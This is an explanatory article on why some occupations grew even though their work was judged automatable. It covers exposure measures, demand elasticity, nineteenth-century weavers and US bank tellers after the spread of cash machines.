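# Occupations that grew although their work was judged automatable

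## How a job can grow while machines take over its tasks

Automation, the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do, usually takes over an occupation's tasks a few at a time. A task is one piece of work, such as cashing a cheque or proofreading a contract, and an occupation is a set of tasks that the same person does. When machines take over some of those tasks, the job remains with fewer or different ones, and the number of people who hold it can rise or fall. James Bessen, in *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, looked at the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Others disappeared for different reasons, such as falling demand for boarding houses and the obsolescence of the telegraph. Many occupations lost tasks to machines but survived, and some grew. Weaving jobs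 increased in the nineteenth century while machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth.

### What it means to call a job automatable

Calling a job automatable can mean that machines could do all of it, or that they could do or speed up some of its tasks. Two Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne (2013), used the first meaning in *The Future of Employment*. They worked from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do and which abilities they need. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they hand-labelled 70 occupations they felt confident about, giving each a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent what machines still did badly, with three for dexterity and cramped work spaces, two for originality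 and the fine arts, and four for dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others).

A classifier, a program that learns which patterns in the ratings go with which label, trained on the 70 occupations and then scored all 702 in the data between 0 and 1. Frey and Osborne called the score a probability of computerisation and drew lines at 0.3 and 0.7. Occupations above the upper line held 47 percent of US employment, those below the lower line 33 percent, and those in between 19 percent. Some of their scores:

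| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | 0.99 |
| Bank tellers | 0.98 |
| Telephone operators | 0.97 |
| General office clerks | 0.96 |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
| Airline pilots | 0.18 |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.0042 |

The scores look more precise than the method justifies. Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of their labels and tested how well it ranked the other half. It did well (0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but the test measured only agreement with their own labels. The data recorded no occupation that machines had actually eliminated, so a score of 0.98 for tellers means that tellers resemble, on nine ratings, the jobs that a group of researchers in 2013 thought machines could do.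 In their review *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues also find the classifier's accuracy unclear and single out its high scores for cooks and waiters as surprising. Frey and Osborne had labelled waiters 0 (not automatable) by hand, but the classifier gave them 0.94.

Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would be lost. They considered only whether machines could replace people over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They acknowledged leaving out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and political resistance, as well as cases in which a machine takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others.

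Most later researchers have rated tasks instead of whole jobs. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had human raters and, separately, GPT-4 judge whether access to a language model would cut the time each task in O\*NET takes by at least half, at the same quality. In their main measure, a task counts in full if an ordinary chatbot would be enough, and at half weight if someone would first have to build software around the model. On that measure, about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 percent had at least half. The test does not separate tasks where the model would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one, and Eloundou and colleagues did not intend it to.

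The half weight is a convention, and it strongly affects the estimates. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used the 2023 ratings to recompute how many Americans work in occupations with exposure above 0.5. The number is 5.5 million if the software still to come gets no weight, 36.2 million at half weight and 74.1 million at full weight. No data can settle which weight is right, since the choice is about how much unrealised potential to count today.

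Another approach is to record what people already use AI for. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matched work-related Claude queries from August and November 2025 to O\*NET tasks. These data cover actual use, but only by one company's customers. When Mouchel and colleagues matched the data to their own task list, 7.6 percent of tasks had use above the reporting threshold.

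The measures also disagree about who is exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared them and found that Frey and Osborne's scores fall as wages rise (a correlation of −0.56), while those of Eloundou and colleagues rise with wages (0.42). They conclude that researchers have not agreed on what a high score means for the worker. Exposure is only the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, as judged by raters or measured from use. It is not a forecast of job loss, which also depends on whether a firm adopts the technology, whether it hands over the task, and what then happens to employment. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats these as separate stages.

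### Output times labour per unit

Employment in an occupation, measured in hours, is by definition output times labour per unit, the hours of human work that go into one unit of the product. Automation reduces labour per unit, which lowers demand for workers (the displacement effect). It also makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it, which raises demand for workers (the productivity effect). The occupation grows when the productivity effect is larger.

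How responsive do buyers have to be? Suppose machines take over a share *s* of the labour in each unit and cost next to nothing to run. Labour per unit falls to 1 − *s* of its old level. Suppose also that this labour made up a share *c* of the product's cost and that the whole saving reaches the price, so that the price falls to 1 − *cs* of its old level. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent, and let it stay constant. Sales then grow by a factor of (1 − *cs*)<sup>−ε</sup>, and employment after automation, relative to before, is

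$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = (1-s)\,(1-cs)^{-\varepsilon}$$

Setting this ratio to 1 and taking logarithms gives the elasticity at which employment just holds:

$$\varepsilon^{*} = \frac{\ln(1-s)}{\ln(1-cs)}$$

Take *s* = 0.4. If labour is the whole cost (*c* = 1), the numerator and denominator are the same and the break-even elasticity is 1. The old output now needs 600 hours instead of 1,000, the price falls by 40 percent, sales rise to 1,667 units, and the work comes back to 1,000 hours. Customers spend exactly what they spent before, and all of it still goes to labour. If labour is half of the cost (*c* = 0.5), the price falls by only 20 percent, and the elasticity has to be ln 0.6 / ln 0.8, or about 2.3. With an elasticity of 1, sales would reach 1,250 units and the work would shrink to 750 hours. Other values give these break-even elasticities:

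| Share of labour automated | Labour is all of the cost | Labour is half of the cost | Labour is a quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 40 percent | 1.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 90 percent | 1.0 | 3.9 | 9.0 |

When labour is the whole cost, the break-even elasticity of demand does not depend on the share of work automated. It is the same for a job that loses 90 percent of its labour per unit as for one that loses 10 percent. So a high exposure score does not settle whether a job will shrink, even if machines take over every exposed task. Survival by this route is hard when labour is a small part of the final price, because even a large gain in productivity then barely lowers the price, so demand grows little and most of the saved hours are lost. At *s* = 1 no labour remains whatever the elasticity, which is why Bessen insists on separating partial from complete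 automation.

These assumptions mostly favour the worker. If firms keep half of the saving as profit, the price changes as if *c* were halved, and the break-even elasticity rises from 2.3 to 4.8. If the machine costs 90 percent as much as the labour it replaces, the price in the same example falls by 2 percent and the break-even elasticity is about 25. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues recount that the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors call this "so-so automation", in which the machine is good enough for a firm to install but not good enough to make the product much cheaper. However, the formula also leaves out two effects that could help workers: any improvement in quality that wins customers at the old price, and any new tasks for people that the technology creates. Exposure also differs from *s*. If 40 percent of a job's working time passes the test of Eloundou and colleagues, and those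 tasks go exactly twice as fast, labour per unit falls by 20 percent.

The Jevons paradox occurs when demand is elastic enough that using an input more efficiently raises the total amount used. William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in *The Coal Question* (1865), rejecting the idea that economical use of fuel reduces consumption: "The very contrary is the truth" (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024). When the input is labour, less work per unit leads to more work in total once the elasticity of demand exceeds the break-even value.

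The elasticity of demand depends on which product is considered. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) gives the example of self-driving grocery delivery. Cheaper delivery leads to more deliveries, so the people who pick the orders in the shop face elastic demand and have more work. Demand for groceries as a whole is inelastic, because households soon have all the food they want and will hardly buy more.

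*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can take on AI workers as well as people, and its results depend heavily on this elasticity. When it is 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. At 4 and 8, unemployment rises by 0.7 and 0.3 points, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work either way. The losses at 1.5 are consistent with the arithmetic above, because the break-even point is above 1 whenever costs include anything besides labour. These results come from a model, and real elasticities are hard to know in advance.

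### Five reasons a job may survive

Elastic demand is the reason economists discuss most, and it applies even when machines do everything predicted of them. The other four reasons keep labour per unit of output from falling as far as one would expect from the exposure score.

The law may require a person to do the task, or to be present while a machine does it. Frey and Osborne gave the example of driverless cars. California and Nevada were changing their laws to allow them in 2013, and Frey and Osborne expected that other states would need to make similar changes.

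Liability can have the same effect without such a rule. A firm that would have to pay damages for a missed diagnosis or a bad audit may prefer to pay a person to check each case. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on AI as an assistant, give the example of flying an aeroplane, where the stakes are so high that people are unlikely to leave the machine unsupervised.

Two tasks are complementary when doing more of one makes the other more valuable. A car needs both a welded chassis and brakes, and faster welding does not get the brakes fitted. If a product needs every task, the tasks that machines leave to workers become the bottleneck that limits total output, and workers spend their freed hours on them. Frey and Osborne expected this in law. They put the probability of computerisation at 0.94 for paralegals and 0.035 for lawyers, and expected cheap computerised research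 to make lawyers more productive for some time before it threatened their jobs.

A job may also grow because the machine expected to do its work does not work yet. Predictions of what machines will be able to do have a poor record in both directions. Frey and Osborne recall that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1970 expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. They also recall that two economists in 2004 thought a left turn against oncoming traffic was too hard to program, six years before Google announced its self-driving cars. Language models' ratings of tasks have a similar problem. In 2023, GPT-4 placed 41.4 percent of tasks in the class that needs further software or image tools, while the newer models that Mouchel and colleagues supplied with evidence about current systems placed only 12 to 24 percent there.

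Some of these reasons last longer than others. A better machine removes the last of them, a legislature can repeal a rule in one session, and demand can stop being elastic once people have as much of the product as they want. A job may also grow for several of these reasons at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one caused the growth.

### Growth that only coincides with exposure

Employment can grow in an occupation exposed to automation without automation causing the growth. Suppose that over twenty years a population grows by 20 percent, each person buys as much of a service as before, and machines cut labour per unit by 15 percent. Employment in the occupation rises by 2 percent (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02), but it is 15 percent lower than it would have been without the machines. Rising income can also offset the labour saved by machines, particularly in health care, where spending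 tends to grow faster than household income. So can deregulation, if it lets firms open in places that were closed to them.

The only fair comparison is with the same occupation in a world without the machines. Nobody can observe that world, so researchers compare occupations with different exposure and try to hold other things equal. These controls often change the result. In South Korea, employment was higher in occupations more exposed to AI, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the relation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other variables. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that exposed jobs in the United States were already doing worse before the chatbot came out in late 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the harm done by ChatGPT.

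Whether an occupation grew also depends on the measure. In the example above, if total employment grew with the population, the occupation gained 2 percent in headcount while its share of all jobs fell by 15 percent. Hours can fall while headcount rises, if more of the workers are part-time. Wages can move in the opposite direction from both. David Autor and Neil Thompson, as summarised by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, argue that a tool that lowers the expertise a job needs lets more people do it, so employment rises and pay falls, whereas a tool that removes only the easy tasks leaves a job that fewer people can do and that pays better.

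A change may appear first in entry-level hiring, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. The occupation can then look stable for years in a count of only the people already in it. The trade publication TechInformed reported that Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25. In the simulation at an elasticity of 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs that people lost, and layoffs for 8.6.

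## Cotton weavers in the nineteenth century

In 1802 an American weaver worked one handloom. By 1902 a weaver minded seven or eight power looms and made more than 25 times as much similar cloth per hour. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, traced that gain invention by invention. A handloom weaver raised and lowered the lengthwise threads (the warp), threw a shuttle with the crosswise thread (the weft) between them, beat each new thread into place and wound up the finished cloth. The first power looms did all this, and a skilled weaver could tend two of them. People still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and free stuck shuttles.

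Later inventions reduced the work left to weavers. From 1825 a mill at Waltham, Massachusetts, used a device that kept the cloth stretched to its full width without weavers having to reset it repeatedly by hand, as they had before. In the 1870s mills adopted the weft fork, which stopped the loom when the weft broke or ran out. Cheaper steam power and sturdier frames let mills run the looms faster.

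Bessen estimates that these inventions alone would have let each weaver mind about twice as many looms, but the actual number rose sevenfold. *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012) attributes much of the rest of the increase to better workers, who spent less time watching the looms. A novice might keep a loom running only a fifth of the time. The tasks that machines didn't do took skill, and practice at them also saved labour.

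A 25-fold rise in output per hour cuts labour per yard by 96 percent, slightly less than the 98 percent that *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) gives. The 96 percent figure covers only the weaving itself, but hand weavers also prepared and starched their warps, which may explain part of the gap. With a 98 percent saving, cloth that had taken 1,000 hours takes 20, so output has to grow more than 50-fold before weavers have more work than they started with. With a 96 percent saving, it has to grow more than 25-fold. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017) reports that American consumption of cotton cloth grew 100-fold during the century, well past both thresholds.

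The jobs that grew were factory jobs. American mills did not adopt the power loom until 1814, so a count of factory weavers starts near zero and leaves out everyone who wove at home. Bessen estimates that households still made 9.6 million yards of cotton cloth in 1820, the equivalent of about 5,600 full-time jobs. That is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of jobs the mills later provided, but the estimate excludes the wool and linen that families also wove.

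### Demand that becomes saturated

Bessen's explanation starts with how much people value different uses of cloth. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its owner, a second set less, and curtains perhaps less again. People buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price. When cloth is expensive, they buy it for only a few uses, so a lower price increases sales by a large proportion. According to Bessen, the average adult had one set of clothing in the early nineteenth century. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets, and further price cuts increased sales only slightly.

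To put this in symbols, let *F*(*p*) be the share of all possible uses that are worth less than the price *p*, and let *f*(*p*) be the density of uses worth exactly *p*. The quantity bought is then 1 − *F*(*p*), as a share of the most that people would ever want, and the price elasticity of demand is

$$\varepsilon(p) = \frac{p\,f(p)}{1-F(p)}$$

Bessen assumes that labour is the whole cost, so the price falls in step with labour per yard and the break-even elasticity is 1. He proves that for several common distributions, including the normal and the lognormal, the elasticity is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. The exponential distribution gives the simplest numbers, because the elasticity then equals the price divided by the average value of a use. In this example the average value is 1:

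| Price of cloth | Share of wants met | Price elasticity | Employment (peak = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 percent | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 percent | 2 | 74 |
| 1 | 37 percent | 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 61 percent | 0.5 | 82 |
| 0.25 | 78 percent | 0.25 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 90 percent | 0.1 | 25 |

Improved machines halve the labour per yard both when the price falls from 4 to 2 and when it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but employment more than triples in the first case and drops by about a third in the second.

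Bessen fitted a lognormal version of this curve to two centuries of American data, using only output per worker-hour to explain consumption per person. His estimated elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, and from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel.

Employment rose and fell roughly as the model predicts. Jobs in cotton textiles grew through the nineteenth century and peaked around 1920. The industry, which by then included synthetic cloth, had 350,000 production workers in 1950, 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011. Primary iron and steel had about 43,000 wage earners in 1860, 222,000 in 1900, 550,000 in 1950 and 100,000 in 2011. The pace of automation does not explain the reversal, since output per hour in cotton grew by 3.0 percent a year from 1820 to 1900, while jobs were increasing, and by 2.9 percent a year over the whole period to 1995.

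Demand for a product can also be elastic because it takes customers from a rival, as steel did from iron. Early steel rails cost much more than iron ones but lasted far longer. By 1883 steel rails were also cheaper, and American mills stopped making iron ones. Some of the new steel jobs therefore replaced jobs in iron.

### Other explanations for the growth

Population accounts for more of the growth in cotton jobs than most retellings of the weaving story allow. The number of Americans rose from 9.6 million in 1820 to 76 million in 1900, or about 2.6 percent a year. If output per hour grows at rate *g* and population at rate *n*, total hours of work grow at roughly

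$$n + (\varepsilon - 1)\,g$$

With population growing 2.6 percent a year and output per hour growing 3.0 percent, total hours of work grow as long as the price elasticity of demand per person is above about 0.13. Jobs could therefore multiply for decades even though demand per person was highly inelastic.

Bessen's elasticities support this reading for the second half of the century. On a lognormal curve through his figures for 1810 and 1995, using the productivity growth he reports for the years between, elasticity drops below 1 sometime between 1850 and 1870. Cotton jobs kept growing for about another fifty years. Cheaper cloth alone seems to have raised employment in the early decades, and afterwards population growth seems to have more than made up for the jobs that better looms would have eliminated. Bessen's employment predictions include population growth, since he multiplies demand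 per person by population.

Over the long run, rising incomes matter less than falling prices. From 1810 to 2011, American income per head rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold and the price of cloth fell by a similar order of magnitude. But the model measures the price of cloth relative to wages, so its elasticity combines the effects of cheaper cloth and higher pay.

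The United States also put a protective tariff on imported cotton cloth in 1816. A tariff makes cloth more expensive, so it cannot explain why Americans bought more of it, but it can move weaving from Lancashire to Massachusetts. Bessen's measure of demand includes both imported and domestic cloth, so such a shift has little effect on his elasticities. It does affect the job count, because some of the new American jobs replaced British ones.

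Raw cotton and transport are harder to rule out, since both made cloth cheaper independently of the loom. The American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) repeat these figures in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* and note that the expansion went with harsher slavery and the forced migration of enslaved people. Canals and railways then cut the cost of bringing cloth to buyers. In Bessen's data, output per hour and the ratio of wages to cloth prices have a correlation of 0.98, as one would expect if labour savings drove the price, but any two series that both rise for more than a century will correlate closely.

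In another check, Bessen replaced output per hour with the calendar year and its square, and in cotton the new predictions had a correlation of 0.971 with the old ones. This reassured him that surges in demand, which can affect productivity, had not distorted the results. It also means that anything that changed steadily over the period, such as freight rates, could fit the curve about as well as output per hour. The evidence that demand for cloth became saturated is therefore stronger than the evidence that the loom caused most of the fall in its price. The timing does support a role for the machines, because consumption of cotton cloth soared after American mills adopted the power loom, and consumption of steel grew after they adopted the Bessemer process, a cheap way of making it, in 1856.

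### Imports and the decline

Imports are the obvious alternative explanation for the fall in jobs. Bessen compared the actual losses with those his model predicts from rising productivity and saturated demand alone.

| Industry and period | Production jobs lost | Losses the model predicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton and synthetic textiles, 1950–2011 | 334,000 | 238,000 | 71 percent |
| Cotton and synthetic textiles, 1995–2011 | 104,000 | 36,000 | 35 percent |
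| Steel, 1950–2011 | 450,000 | 361,000 | 80 percent |

The remainder covers trade, the recession and any change in taste. The model accounts for nearly all of the textile losses until the mid-1990s, but only about a third after that. Most of the later damage was indirect. Imported cloth was still only 8.9 percent of the market in 2005, but clothing factories had moved abroad and bought their cloth there, so American mills lost their customers.

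The model works least well in these last decades. Bessen's measure of consumption per person leaves out the cloth in imported clothes, so he had to end the estimates in 1995 for textiles and in 1982 for steel, where imported machinery and metal goods caused the same problem. The very low late elasticities therefore describe markets just before foreign competition made this kind of measurement impossible.

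### The handloom weavers

In Britain, the automation of spinning at first made handloom weaving a mass occupation. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. Weaving became the bottleneck, and anyone who could work a loom was in demand. The number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, they reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

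Then their pay collapsed while their numbers were still rising:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly wage, in pence | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly wage, in pence | 121 | 124 |

The number of handloom weavers grew in these years despite automation, but their real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, but only 103 pounds in 1818–1825. By the 1830s weavers were thought to be working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for much less money than before.

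Piece rates for cotton weaving were already falling soon after 1800, when people still did nearly all of it by hand, so the power loom was not the only cause. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. Even if each had done the work of seven and a half handlooms, which they did not do until the mid-1820s, they would have replaced 18,000 of the 212,000 weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so people kept joining the trade as its pay fell. Power looms mattered more later, when their number rose to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833.

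Handloom weavers stayed in their trade partly because they disliked factory discipline but mostly, in Acemoglu and Johnson's account, because they had few other jobs to go to. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and no other industry nearby was booming. The number of handloom weavers held at around 240,000 until 1831. Although cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, power-loom weaving never employed nearly as many people as handloom weaving had at its peak, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. America's figures look much better, partly because it had far fewer hand weavers of cotton to displace.

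Real wages in British cotton factories fell by about 10 percent between 1806 and 1820. Bessen describes factory wages as stagnant for decades, until mills had standardised skills and training. In the late nineteenth century, weavers' wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers. Bessen attributes this to the growing value of the skills that machines had not replaced, such as coordinating work across several looms.

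## Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers serve customers at the counter of a branch, mostly by taking deposits, cashing cheques and paying out cash. Cash machines (automated teller machines, or ATMs) do the most common of these tasks. Chemical Bank installed the first one in the United States in 1969, at a branch on Long Island, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. The country had about 100,000 of them in the early 1990s and 400,000 by 2010. The number of tellers, if anything, rose over the thirty years to 2011, when President Obama cited the machines as an example of businesses learning to manage with fewer workers.

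Bessen gave the explanation that most people now repeat. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, so branches became cheaper to run. Banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time with customers whose needs a machine could not meet, especially small businesses, and they could sell these customers profitable services. Autor (2015) repeated this explanation in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* and added that the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although tellers fell as a share of all jobs.

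Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, thought that the cash machine "may be more a representative example than an exception". Autor, however, warned against treating it as typical, because a teller who can count money but cannot sell is unlikely to do well at a modern bank.

### Staff per branch

Bessen's two figures together imply that the number of urban tellers fell. If the number of tellers per branch drops from 20 to 13 and the number of branches grows by 43 percent, the total falls by 7 percent. The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to keep the number of tellers level. Some retellings start from 21 tellers per branch, which makes the loss 11 percent. The figures are consistent with Bessen's conclusion that teller jobs did not disappear, but not with the claim that new branches more than made up for the tellers lost at each one.

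The figures of 20 and 13 are probably counts of all branch employees, not just tellers. Hannan and Hanweck (2008), in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, a Federal Reserve working paper, estimated that a commercial bank branch in the average urban market had about 20 employees in 1988, 16 in 1994 and a little over 13 in 2004. The years and numbers are the same as Bessen's, but Hannan and Hanweck counted all employees, including managers and loan officers. Their estimates are rough because the census data showed only how many bank offices fell into each size band, such as 10 to 19 employees. They used the midpoint of each band and left out offices with 100 or more employees.

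National totals show the same pattern. Ellen Florian reported in *Fortune*, as quoted in the blog post *Banking sector business model* (2004), that the United States had 58,000 branches and 484,000 tellers in 1985, and close to 75,000 branches and 539,000 tellers by 2004. On her figures, tellers per branch fell 14 percent, from 8.3 to 7.2, but the number of branches rose 29 percent, so the number of tellers rose 11 percent. At thirteen tellers per branch, 75,000 branches would have employed 975,000 tellers, nearly twice the number she reported.

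Some of the growth in commercial bank branches came from branches changing owners. Commercial banks had 39 percent more branches in 2006 than in 1988, but savings associations, which traditionally took savings deposits and made home loans, had far fewer. Hannan and Hanweck found that the two together had only 12 percent more. The US population grew by 21 percent between 1988 and 2005, so the number of branches per person fell. If Florian's branch figures cover only commercial banks, as their fast growth suggests, while the teller figures include savings associations, then the number of tellers per branch fell by less than 14 percent.

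### Two counts of tellers

Estimates of the number of bank tellers around 2010 differ by almost a factor of two because they cover different workers. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* has the number rising from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010. A US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey of employers, which includes part-time tellers, gives a similar total for 2010. FRED's *Employed full time* series, which is based on a government survey of households, gives 332,000 for 2010 and covers only tellers who work full time for a wage or salary.

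The employer figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2025 figures are from *Tellers*, a page of its occupational handbook, and the earlier ones are from *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and the editions for May 2004, May 2007 and May 2011.

| Year | All tellers (employers) | Full-time tellers (households) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2004 | 552,860 | 301,000 |
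| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | 283,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

The figure of 600,000 matches the employer count for 2007 better than the count for 2010. The two counts move together, and both fell by almost half between 2007 and 2025.

Much of the long-run growth came before cash machines were common. If there were just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, about 500,000 in 1980 and at most 600,000 in 2010, at least two-thirds of the increase happened in the 1970s. Bessen notes that total bank employment surged from the 1970s to the early 1980s, partly because of deregulation, fell through the 1990s and then grew again. He also calculates that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 percent a year after 2000. A rise in the national total between 1980 and 2010 is therefore compatible with a small fall in urban tellers between 1988 and 2004, a period that includes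 the slump of the 1990s.

The long-run comparison also depends on the starting year. There are about a third fewer tellers today than in 1980, but the employer count of 339,200 is higher than the number in 1970. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, said in an interview that there are more bank tellers today than when the ATM was created. That may be literally true on the employer count, but total US employment has roughly doubled since 1970.

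### Laws on opening branches

Many states used to limit the branches a bank could open. They relaxed these rules in the 1980s and 1990s, while cash machines were spreading, so it is easy to confuse the two as causes of the growth in branches. Autor mentions deregulation in passing as another reason for that growth. The old rules may even have helped the machines spread. The essayist David Oks points out that cash machines did not legally count as branches, so banks could put them where they could not legally open a branch (Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*).

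Hannan and Hanweck measured the effect of state branching laws on the number of bank branches in more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004. They compared each market with itself over time, after removing changes common to all markets in a given year. Because states changed their laws in different years, this method can separate the effect of the laws from national trends. Once a state allowed banks to open branches anywhere within it, its urban markets had about 10 percent more branches and its rural markets about 5 percent more. In Illinois, which had been unusually strict, the number of bank offices grew by about 66 percent between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27 percent nationally for commercial banks.

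The same method cannot show the effect of cash machines, because they spread across the whole country at once and the adjustment for national trends removes their effect. Hannan and Hanweck say that technology was probably the main reason branches had fewer staff, but that they could not measure its effect. They also found that staff per branch fell fastest in the markets where the number of branches grew fastest. This fits Bessen's account, in which smaller staffs make it worthwhile to open more branches. It would also happen if new branches, such as supermarket counters, were smaller than old ones, and Hannan and Hanweck do not claim to know which caused which.

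Their other estimates suggest that growth in population and income could account for the increase in branches without cash machines. An urban market with 10 percent more people had about 7 percent more branches, and one with 10 percent higher real income per head had about 6 percent more. Between 1988 and 2005 the US population grew by 21 percent and total real disposable income by 66 percent. Applying the urban estimates to that growth gives about 38 percent more branches with no change in law or technology, but the number of branches of banks and savings associations grew by only 12 percent. The calculation is rough because it extends urban estimates to the whole country. Something else, perhaps mergers or the failure of savings associations, must have held the number down. Cash machines may have kept open some branches that banks would otherwise have closed.

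Cheaper cotton cloth sold because people wanted more of it, whereas a new bank branch often took customers from another bank. Hannan and Hanweck describe banks as choosing between paying higher interest and being closer to customers to attract deposits. Growth of this kind can stop once most people have a branch nearby, just as demand for cloth stopped growing.

### What the machines did to tellers' work

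The most direct evidence on whether cash machines saved teller labour comes from one large bank in south-eastern Pennsylvania. Banker and Kauffman (1989), in *Quantifying the Business Value of Information Technology*, collected three months of records from 1986 for 87 of its branches. A deposit took about 40 percent more of a teller's time at branches with a cash machine than at branches without one, although the difference was weakly significant. They found no clear difference for other transactions. They suggest that customers made simple deposits at the machine and brought complicated ones to the counter. If so, the transactions left to tellers took longer on average, and a machine that handled a third of a branch's transactions would have saved less than a third of its teller time.

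To estimate how many transactions the machines took over from tellers, Banker and Kauffman compared machines at branches with machines elsewhere, holding constant things like local income, foot traffic and visibility. A machine at a branch handled about a third more transactions, and they assumed that all of the extra ones would otherwise have gone to tellers. One suburban machine processed 18,507 transactions in the three months, and they attributed 4,687 of them to its location at a branch. At 90 cents per counter transaction, that saved $4,218 of teller labour.

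That comes to about 70 transactions per working day. If each had taken a teller two minutes, the machine would have saved less than a third of one full-time job. By 2004 customers used the machines far more, so the saving was probably larger, but it would have had to be many times larger to account for a branch losing seven tellers. The estimate could be too high or too low. Customers might never have taken some of the extra transactions to a teller, while machines away from branches could have spared tellers some work. A merger had disrupted the bank's records, so Banker and Kauffman could not compare the same branch before and after it got a machine.

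A few years later, total employment in commercial banks was falling. Morisi (1996), in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*, an article in the BLS's journal, blamed bank failures and mergers, and added that cash machines "may have contributed as well". Morisi was cautious because so much else was changing. Congress had begun to free interest rates in 1980, and banks then competed harder for depositors and looked for ways to cut costs. They were also computerising their back offices, including the handling of cheques, which saved labour away from the counter. Morisi reports that output per hour in commercial banks rose by 10.8 percent between 1992 and 1993, more than in any other non-manufacturing industry that the BLS measured.

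The evidence that tellers' work changed is stronger than the evidence that it became more valuable. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook describes banks training tellers to spot customers who might want financial services, explain the products and refer the customers to specialised sales staff, so other employees often made the sale. Florian, by contrast, wrote that many tellers were selling pension accounts and mortgages themselves. If selling had made tellers much more valuable to banks, their real pay should have risen. In the employer survey, their median hourly wage rose from $9.81 in 2002 to $11.82 in May 2011, or by about 20 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 25 percent. Their real pay therefore fell in the years when, according to Bessen, the tasks left to them by machines were becoming more valuable. A plentiful supply of people able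 to do the job could explain this, since tellers need only a high school diploma and short training.

### Mobile banking and the decline after 2010

The number of full-time tellers fell just as their story became famous, from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Oks argues that the smartphone was the cause, and distinguishes automating the tasks in a workplace from making the workplace unnecessary. Cash machines did tellers' tasks more cheaply, but customers still came to the branch, so banks had reasons to keep people there. With a banking app, customers can check a balance, pay a bill or deposit a cheque without going to a branch, and a bank with few visitors needs neither the branch nor its tellers.

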